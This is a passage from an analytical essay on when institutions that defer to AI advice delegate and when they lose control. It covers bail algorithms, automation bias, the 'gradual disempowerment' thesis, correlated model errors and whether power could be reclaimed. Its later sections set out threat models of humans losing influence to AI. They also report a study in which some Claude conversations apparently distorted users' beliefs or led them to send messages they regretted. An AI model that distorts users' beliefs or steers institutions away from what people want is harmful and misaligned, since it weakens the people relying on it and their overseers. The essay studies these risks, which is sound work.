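The first is to evaluate AI systems for their effect on human agency, as well as their accuracy and safety. For a panel, this could mean reversing a sample of the AI's recommendations and counting how many votes change.

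A minimum level of human participation would be harder to define. A rule that each member must read a tenth of the files would achieve little unless at least three members judged the same files without following the machine. Even then, the rule might do harm if the machine is much better than they are at judging the files.

An auditor could track over time whether the groups of people who can settle a decision by themselves are shrinking. To do this, the auditor would need records of how members behave as well as a list of who they are.

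A test of reversibility would check whether the institution could still make its decisions without the machine. The panel might switch the machine off for a month and compare its rulings with a higher court's. If years of deferring had reduced each member's accuracy from 70% to 60%, a majority of five would be right in 68% of cases, down from 84%. The office's ordinary error statistics would not reveal this decline as long as the machine kept working. However, some claimants would get worse decisions during the month. The panel could avoid most of this harm by running the test on old appeals that the higher court has already decided.

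## How delegation differs from loss of control

Ministers were signing papers written by their officials long before AI could draft them. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that the political master is always, next to the trained official, "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was as true of an elected parliament as of a king.

British law allows officials to make decisions on a minister's behalf. In 1943 a company called Carltona complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal answered that no minister could personally attend to everything a department does. It treated the official's decision as the minister's own and left Parliament to hold the minister to account. Counting the approval of other people's work as a loss of control would mean that every modern state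 lost control generations ago.

A panel also has limited attention, so if it rereads every file it could safely leave to a machine, it has less time for claimants with unusual cases.

### When overrides make decisions worse

People can also have good reason to defer to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm there scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judges often override its recommendations.

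Some judges release more people than others, so comparing their raw results with the algorithm's would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, the researchers asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their behavior from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

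On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but seem to have made better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

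A court that wanted only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests should therefore tell most of its judges to follow the algorithm. Judges and algorithms are unusually easy to compare on bail decisions, because the law gives judges a single objective. At sentencing, judges may pursue several objectives at once, so one who looks inaccurate may be pursuing a different objective from the one being measured.

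Machines have also caught up in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an office's choice of which machines to consult matters a good deal.

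A different test gives a similar result, though on weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, because people and bots competed in the same season.

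A committee that overrules advisers this good just to show that it is in charge harms the people it serves. The calculation for the appeals panel showed that a committee should defer to the machine, even when its members unanimously disagree with it, if the machine is accurate enough.

### What it means to be in control

Weber thought officials added to their power by keeping their knowledge secret. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), he wanted parliament to have a right of inquiry so that it could find out what they knew. On this view, a master who knows less than the experts can depend on them, but has to keep the power to question them.

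*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. This definition starts from what people want to do, whereas most writers on the subject use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Neither do goals achieved by luck, so a lottery winner wasn't in control of winning.

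Control in this sense has four requirements:

- *Setting and resetting goals.* Whoever is in control can choose goals, and can change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- *A control loop.* They find out what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then look again.
- *Requisite variety.* This term comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and means enough capacity to deal with whatever happens. A heater that can't cope with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.
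- *Alignment.* The goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards requisite variety. The signing panel, which approves sixty files in an afternoon, can reject any recommendation, but it never rejects one on the merits, so its veto gives it no capacity to correct a bad decision.

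Control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks. If one driver skids off the road, the company loses control of that truck but can still deliver the parcels by sending another. If an earthquake stops most of its trucks, it loses control of its deliveries too. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci for the stronger point that people sometimes have to give up control at a lower level to gain it at a higher one, as when a manager gets better research by leaving the researchers alone.

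The trusting panel checked the machine against old cases and reads a sample of files. It has likewise lost control of most individual appeals but still controls how well the town decides them. The Dutch benefits office did roughly the opposite. People reviewed every childcare file that the risk model selected, yet the office failed in its purpose of helping parents pay for childcare.

But the level of a decision depends on whose point of view you take. An appeal that is one of a thousand routine tasks for the town may be the most important decision of the year for a claimant who will lose her flat without the benefit. The town can truthfully say that it is still in control, even though the claimant is not.

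This definition is broad enough to count a broken thermostat as a small loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are nothing new. A more serious difficulty is that people can narrow their goals to what the machine delivers. Suppose a budget committee used to argue about what the town needed, and now wants only a balanced budget by December, which its AI system produces every year. The committee still achieves the goal it sets. Chin and colleagues could reply that the new goal no longer serves the committee's higher ones, but recognizing this requires someone to remember what those were.

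### Five conditions

We can derive from these requirements a set of conditions that separate delegation from abdication, in which people give up control along with the work:

1. Someone with the right to decide chose to delegate, and can reconsider that choice.
2. The scope is limited, so that failure at the task can't ruin the purpose it serves.
3. People can judge the results. Without this, the control loop has no way to detect a mistake.
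4. They can take the power back in practice, which requires staff, time and skill as well as a legal right.
5. The goals stay with people, and the adviser only works out how to achieve them.

The fifth is easy to break without noticing, because a recommendation usually combines a prediction with a value judgment. The bail algorithm predicts how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Turning that prediction into "release" or "detain" requires a cut-off, and Angelova and colleagues point out that the cut-off reflects the designer's preference. If the designer recommends release for anyone with a risk below 20%, a judge who follows the recommendation also accepts the designer's view of how much risk the city should bear.

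In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that an algorithm's recommendations affect decisions in their own right. Bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for the judge. She may find it safer to release someone when she can point to a recommendation, which fits the theory that fear of blame drives some deference. A court that wanted to delegate only the prediction could show judges the score and let them, or the legislature, choose the cut-off.

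Four cases show how the conditions work:

| | Autopilot | Independent central bank | Minister who signs unread papers | Utah's prescribing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chose to delegate | Yes | Yes, by law | Sometimes | Yes |
| Limited scope | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes, very |
| Results can be judged | Usually at once | After a year or two | Seldom | Mostly |
| Power can be taken back | Yes, if the pilot understands the fault | Yes, slowly | On paper | Yes |
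| Goals stay with people | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

#### The autopilot

A pilot chooses the destination, switches the autopilot on and can switch it off. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that aircraft automation also comes with warning lights and with procedures that pilots must know by heart. Most AI advice has nothing similar. A wrong recommendation looks like a right one, so a reviewer can't easily tell when to stop relying on the AI.

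The fatal Boeing 737 Max accidents show why the fourth condition matters. Buijsman and colleagues say the pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it. The pilots had every right to take over, but the condition was not met because they lacked this knowledge.

#### The central bank

The Bank of England has set British interest rates since the late 1990s without asking ministers. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the governor must write an open letter explaining why if inflation misses it by more than a percentage point. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target, although economists still argue about whether it could have done much better.

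Politicians deliberately made it difficult to take the power back, because they may be tempted to cut rates before an election. The fourth condition therefore can't require people to be able to reverse a delegation whenever they like. But the government does know how to reverse this one. The law lets the Treasury give the Bank instructions for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can change the law.

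#### The minister

Whether a minister who signs papers unread is delegating or losing control depends on what she did before they arrived. If she has settled the policy with her officials, agreed which kinds of decision they must bring to her, and arranged for someone to check a sample of the rest, she can sign most papers unread and still meet all five conditions. A minister who simply signs whatever is on her desk would not notice if the department began to follow a policy of its own.

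Officials may also sign papers without reading them because a language model wrote them. In that case, perhaps nobody chose to rely on the model, even though the minister chose to rely on the officials. The same may have happened with Starbucks Korea's "Tank Day" promotion. Chin and colleagues cite a report that the company's investigation found staff had allegedly asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan, and that the tool produced the offensive phrase. If so, AI played a larger part than other accounts establish, but the managers who approved the promotion reportedly never saw the slogan, let alone chose to have AI write it.

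#### The prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

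The stages are a sensible way to collect evidence. If 1% of prescriptions are unsuitable, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 include none, so a clean record at that point proves little. The chance of finding none among 500 is below 1%. Rarer errors could still be missed, since there is about a 61% chance that an error occurring once in 1,000 prescriptions won't appear in the first 500. That risk may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for a drug that could kill someone.

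The weekly check would reveal a rise in errors sooner with a larger sample. If a physician reads 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one error within four weeks.

Chin and colleagues suggest a similar approach for organisations in general, "promoting" an AI system to harder work in small, reversible steps until it does worse than whatever it replaced, and then moving it back. So Utah needs a rule for when physicians should return to approving every prescription, as well as rules for when they may stop.

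### Whether it is wrong to defer to good advice

An arrangement could meet all five conditions and still seem wrong to someone who thinks officials ought to make up their own minds. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) defend a version of that view in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which people consider that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak kind with negligence and concentrate on the strong kind.

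People sometimes follow AI advice against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others (2024) in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's record. Among those who thought it very likely that the partner would not cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when an AI supposedly advised them to cooperate. Advice attributed to a human expert made no significant difference.

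#### The official's autonomy

Jovchevski and colleagues first object that strong automation bias interferes with people's autonomy, meaning their ability to act on their own beliefs and values. They imagine a radiologist whose software classifies a spot on a lung as harmless. She notices that it has irregular edges and that the patient smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, and judges that it is probably not harmless. But she believes the software knows better, so she sends the patient home. On their account, she is acting against her own judgement and not governing herself.

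They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure and has good reason to trust the software more. That exception may be large. Suppose harmless and dangerous spots are equally common, the software is right 95% of the time, she is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right 83% of the time. If it calls a spot harmless, she can consistently believe that the spot looks dangerous to her and that it is probably harmless.

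She may still be wrong to send the patient home, because there is a 17% chance that the spot is dangerous and a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan. If it is twenty times worse, she should order the scan whenever the chance is above about 5%. Her mistake would be to let the software determine whether to order a scan as well as how likely the spot is to be dangerous, which breaks the fifth condition.

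Jovchevski and colleagues also make a version of the argument that doesn't rely on inconsistency. Institutions often require staff to justify every departure from a recommendation, and staff who rarely exercise judgement lose confidence in their own. Eventually they may stop seeing themselves as having the authority to decide. This seems a real harm to the staff, but it is less clear why a claimant should mind, since the town did not set up the panel for its members' self-fulfilment. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that people often give up autonomy in one task to have more of it in pursuing their higher goals, though they worry more about giving it up in decision-making than in mental arithmetic.

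#### The duty to judge

The second objection concerns what officials owe to others. Jovchevski and colleagues borrow it from the debate on autonomous weapons, where some philosophers argue that respect for human dignity requires a person to make a moral judgement before anyone is killed. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions, the person in the loop owes a justification based on the facts of the case. It is not enough to say that there was evidence against the recommendation but the system is usually right. They find a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a system that openly had the authority to decide.

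Jovchevski and colleagues do not blame every reviewer who fails to judge. In their view, if intelligence officers really had only seconds to check each target that Israel's Lavender system proposed, this would be wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, because the officers had no reasonable chance to verify anything. The main responsibility would then lie with whoever set the pace.

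The duty is harder to defend when nobody's life is at stake and the machine is clearly better. A doctor who acts on a blood test relies on the laboratory's track record, and few patients feel insulted by that. High stakes also make accuracy more important. A defendant who stays in jail because a judge weighed his case personally and got it wrong may wish the judge had followed the algorithm.

Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference isn't inherently wrong, and can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they can't verify. Their argument is strongest against panels that only pretend to judge. If a town tells claimants that five people will judge their appeals, it owes them that judgement. The trusting panel avoids this objection only if it tells claimants that it defers to the system.

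### Legitimacy and good decisions

Telling people openly that a machine decides doesn't give it the right to decide. The legal philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy", and argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning the right to impose them on people who disagree. In his view, legitimate procedures must allow people to take part and to understand the reasons for a decision. Algorithms that exclude people, or whose reasoning nobody can follow, make it harder to meet these conditions, even if their decisions are good.

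Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund granted in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but asked: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question applies to a machine with an excellent record. Danaher considered resisting such systems, or adapting people and institutions to keep up with them. He doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value.

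One reply is that citizens are owed good decisions first. The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He was writing about voters, but the argument applies to panels too. If a panel wrongly refuses a woman's benefit because its members insisted on deciding for themselves, their participation doesn't help her pay her rent. She also had no say in who sat on the panel, so she may not feel that she took part in the decision.

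This reply is persuasive where people agree on what a good decision is. Bail decisions come close to this, because the law specifies what judges should try to prevent. The reply is much weaker for setting a town budget or deciding how generous a benefit should be, because people disagree about the goal itself. Calling a machine's budget "better" assumes an answer to the question the vote was supposed to settle.

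People can also take part without deciding every case. Citizens can influence the inflation target through the government they elect without voting on interest rates. Similarly, they could choose the aims of an appeals system, see its error rates and vote out those who run it. That would answer much of Danaher's worry about participation, but it would do less for understanding, because a claimant who asks why she lost wants reasons about her own case. A panel could meet that demand by letting a machine decide most appeals and having a person hear anyone who disputes the result.

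Such hearings might also improve the decisions. The judges who outperformed the bail algorithm seem to have used information it lacked, and a defendant can supply some of that information if asked.

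## The argument that deference leads to disempowerment

A town can let an AI system decide most of its benefit appeals, hear anyone who disputes the result, and still control how well its appeals system works. Keeping that control becomes harder if the court above the appeals panel, the ministry that funds it and the parliament that writes its rules all defer to AI too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over institutions like these without any AI system trying to seize power.

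Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why governments, markets and cultures serve people at all. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the researchers think it may matter more that these systems need human work. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers can't neglect them for long, and its officials can refuse an order. They compare a state run by AI with countries that live off oil, whose governments need less from their citizens and so can give them less attention.

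In the paper's account of government, politicians would still seem to be in charge, but might turn to AI more and more often to learn which laws they should adopt, how to word them, and even what the current law says. This state might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and better public services. Its citizens would still vote, but their votes would have less and less influence on what it did.

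The paper assumes that these systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want today, which is open to doubt. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on American policy once they accounted for what the rich and organised interest groups wanted. Other scholars dispute this finding. If it is true, citizens have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to notice and resist a further loss. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that people have some influence now and that AI threatens it.

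The part of their argument that concerns deference can be rebuilt as six premises:

1. Institutions that defer to AI outperform those that don't, so the pressure to defer grows.
2. Habitual deference moves real authority to the AI.
3. People who defer lose the ability to judge the advice.
4. A few models advise many institutions, so their errors coincide and no rival institution catches them.
5. The advice drifts away from what people want.
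6. People can't take the power back.

Researchers have some direct evidence that deference shifts real authority to the AI and weakens people's skills, and that different models make the same errors. The claim about competitive pressure rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and the claims about drift and irreversibility are forecasts.

### Does competition reward deference?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI systems decide, because the AI will be faster and eventually better at choosing investments and suppliers. States face similar pressure from their rivals. The paper gives reasons for this but no measurements.

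Some evidence from particular jobs supports the claim that deferring to AI improves results. For example, bail judges who overrode an algorithm mostly did worse than it did. But recruiters given a better AI did worse than those given a weaker one, so deferring doesn't always improve results.

An institution can also gain by deferring even if its decisions get worse. In a three-hour sitting, the signing panel clears sixty files, while the reviewing panel clears four or five. A council that compares only the cost per appeal will prefer the signing panel, and may never find out how many of that panel's decisions were wrong.

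The larger the advantage of deferring, the faster deference would spread. Suppose 10% of the firms in an industry defer to AI, and the ratio of deferring firms to the others grows by 2% a year. It would take about 220 years for 90% of firms to defer, or about 24 years if the ratio grew by 20% a year. Firms also copy successful rivals, which would speed this up. So the premise requires a large advantage or a lot of copying, and nobody seems to have measured either.

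Many public bodies also have no competitors, since a claimant can't take her appeal to another town. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader objection that gradual scenarios leave out society's reactions. According to Jedlička, both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Real societies have political movements and open conflict over new technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

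Defenders of the premise can answer that bodies without competitors still face backlogs and limited budgets. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will remove it, and that every decision made without people leaves the institution less able to use human judgement next time. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation but warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A country that holds back alone may also fall behind others.

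Jedlička seems right that people will resist, which makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely. This is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI. I would treat the pressure to defer as real but of unknown strength.

### Does habit move real authority?

The premise that routine deference gives the adviser power over decisions has the most support. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser has real authority whenever the principal doesn't know enough to overrule it. Similarly, if three members of a five-member panel always follow a machine, the machine decides every case that goes to a majority vote. People disagree more about when this counts as a loss of human control.

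*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the question in ordinary use. It comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

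A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In validation tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
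| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Potential harm is easily confused with actual harm. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, for instance, reports "signs of reality distortion" in 1 in 1,300 chats, but that is the rate of severe potential for reality distortion. However, Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a lower limit, because a user who later regrets following the AI may never return to say so.

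Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst cases, users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person wouldn't endorse. They don't count deference by itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Nor do they automatically count the loss of a skill, and they give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

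By this definition, the trusting panel isn't disempowered, as long as its tests of the machine were sound. The signing panel is probably disempowered if its members want to judge appeals fairly and believe they are doing so.

The low rates are good evidence against the idea that most people who use a chatbot lose control of their own judgement. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because the study covered single conversations with consumers. An official who pastes a chatbot's policy advice into a memo may show no sign of regret or distorted beliefs.

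The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries. Every Act of Parliament still needs royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. But the monarchy is poor evidence that deference alone can take away real authority and leave the formal kind in place, because British monarchs didn't lose their power just by getting used to taking advice. Parliament won a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and its leaders helped drive out James II in 1688.

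### Do people lose the ability to judge the advice?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, participants had 15 fraction problems to solve, and one group had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

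That gap is probably a large overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If the excluded people would have solved a sixth of the last three problems, including them would shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about 3.

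Liu and colleagues noticed the problem. In their second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand and excluded people based on the results. The third experiment used reading comprehension.

| Experiment | Solved by people who had just lost the AI | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, corrected | 71% | 77% | 10% and 7% |
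| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% and 1% |

The difference in the corrected experiment is modest but statistically significant, although the difference in skipping could be due to chance. How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so some other difference between them could explain the gap. But the result fits an earlier experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. A version designed to act as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

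Liu and colleagues may not have measured a loss of skill, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. They tested people straight after taking the AI away, so the effect might be gone by the next day. The people without AI had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems, and those who had used it may have been annoyed to lose it. But a panel that defers for years also misses out on practice, so the result could still be relevant to institutions even if the difference in practice explains it.

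The best evidence about professionals comes from endoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Other changes at the clinics may explain the drop, because the study was not a randomised experiment.

People can lose a skill and still check work that depends on it. An accountant who has forgotten long division will still notice an absurd total. But a member deciding an appeal has to read the file to judge the recommendation, which is most of what she would have to do to reach a decision herself.

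#### When a whole community stops learning

Acemoglu and colleagues show how lost practice could harm people who never used the AI. In their model, people who get good advice from AI learn less for themselves, and so add less to the general knowledge everyone shares. They don't consider that loss to others when they decide how hard to work.

With less shared knowledge to build on, people gain even less from working things out for themselves, so they reduce their effort further. If they reduce it readily enough, the community can end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none. The more accurate the AI's advice, the more general knowledge the community must start with to avoid ending up with none. Above some level of accuracy, it loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with.

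The model implies that the best level of accuracy can be below perfect, and that a regulator could prevent collapse by deliberately making the advice vaguer. A court seems very unlikely to ask for worse advice. It would be easier to apply the model's finding that better sharing of what people have learned always helps. An appeals system could do this by publishing its panels' reasoned decisions.

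This is theory, and the evidence for it so far is only suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that people asked and answered fewer questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow after chatbots appeared. Programmers may be learning less, or they may be learning as much somewhere else. The theory also predicts that general knowledge will collapse completely only if AI can't produce any of it without people. That assumption seems safer for local matters, such as what counts as a good excuse in a particular town, than for science, where AI already helps to design proteins.

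### Do the errors coincide?

An institution that can't judge the advice it receives might still rely on others to catch its mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, they may fail together. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*.

Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a job applicant. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in ten million. If they all follow the same model's recommendation, that chance is 20%.

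Shared blind spots also weaken appeals. Suppose a benefit office wrongly refuses 5% of claims and every refused claimant appeals. If the court repeats 5% of the office's errors, 0.25% of all claims stay wrongly refused. If the court's AI shares the office's blind spots and repeats half of its errors, 2.5% stay wrongly refused, ten times as many.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, identifies a less obvious problem. In its model of firms choosing from the same applicants, each firm may do best by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. But when they all use it, their decisions can be worse overall than if none had, even without any unusual failure.

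Using models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

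Language models have few large suppliers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. This is only a rough guide, because Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the figure is a year old, and it leaves out much of governments' use.

Uniformity also has advantages. Claimants in different towns get the same treatment, and a developer who finds a flaw in a shared model can correct it for a thousand offices at once. A systematic error can also be easier to find than a thousand unrelated ones, if someone looks at all the offices together. But auditors often find errors by asking why one office's decisions differ from the rest, which fails when every office makes the same mistake. The evidence supports the claim that errors will overlap, but catching them depends on an auditor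 using a different method.

### Does the advice drift from what people want?

Errors that coincide could still be random mistakes in both directions. People lose influence lastingly only if the advice moves away from what they want and continues to move further away.

This could happen through training. Developers use people's ratings of answers to train their models, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values.

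The researchers then tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training an AI with this model therefore probably wouldn't create the problem, but it wouldn't remove it either.

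The share of user-rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route to disempowerment, which would exist even with perfect training. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

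#### Advisers that do what they are told

Critics reply that aligned advisers would prevent this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on every count. On this view, failing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, and people might even gain more effective control of their situation by handing it over.

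Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't sufficient, because institutions can drift away from serving people even when every AI in them does what it was told. Suppose a benefit office's AI drafts decisions that survive appeal, the finance ministry's AI keeps spending within budget, and the governing party's AI looks for policies that win votes. Even with all three working as intended, fewer eligible people could manage to claim the benefit over time, because those who give up don't appeal, don't cost the ministry anything, and may not vote.

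Critics reasonably answer that an AI that really served the minister would tell her what was happening, and she could then change its instructions. Defenders of the argument therefore have to appeal to competition. The minister might understand the warning and still leave the system alone because her government would otherwise fall behind. The fifth premise then depends heavily on the first, for which there is little measurement.

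The danger also depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI serves the head of government personally, the danger is dictatorship, which concentrates power in one person. If it serves the state as an institution, it may not have to follow any particular person's wishes, and ministers could end up approving whatever keeps the institution running.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the risk would remain even if every AI were aligned with its user and developer, and says he knows of no good solution. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that AI that reliably accepts correction would address the problem fairly directly. The commenter isn't sure why Kulveit and colleagues disagree. They may doubt that everyone would get such an AI to represent them, or think that people would lose power even if everyone did. The difference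 matters because the first problem is mainly one of access, and solving it would still leave the second.

Some critics doubt that losing power is necessarily bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people don't generally regret it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia run by benevolent AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly allow for this by separating *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. But aristocrats lost ground to other people in an economy that still needed human work, so their example doesn't show what would happen to people whose work nobody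 needed.

If "aligned" means that an AI wisely serves humanity as a whole, then by definition its advice can't drift. If it means that the AI does what its user and developer want, drift is still possible, though nobody has yet shown that AI advice has caused an institution to drift.

### Could people take the power back?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a claim of permanent disempowerment must prove that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and also permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Showing delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. Even if people had failed to recover their influence by some date, that wouldn't prove they never could.

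This test is hard to meet, and no current evidence comes close. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer authority, their agency weakens, they lose the means of restoring it, and they end up permanently disempowered. They insist that each step needs its own argument. The end state in the RAND model, a single coalition that decides everything, would also fail the test unless something prevented people from changing the rules.

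*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. A slow decline gives people years to see what is going wrong, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to react.

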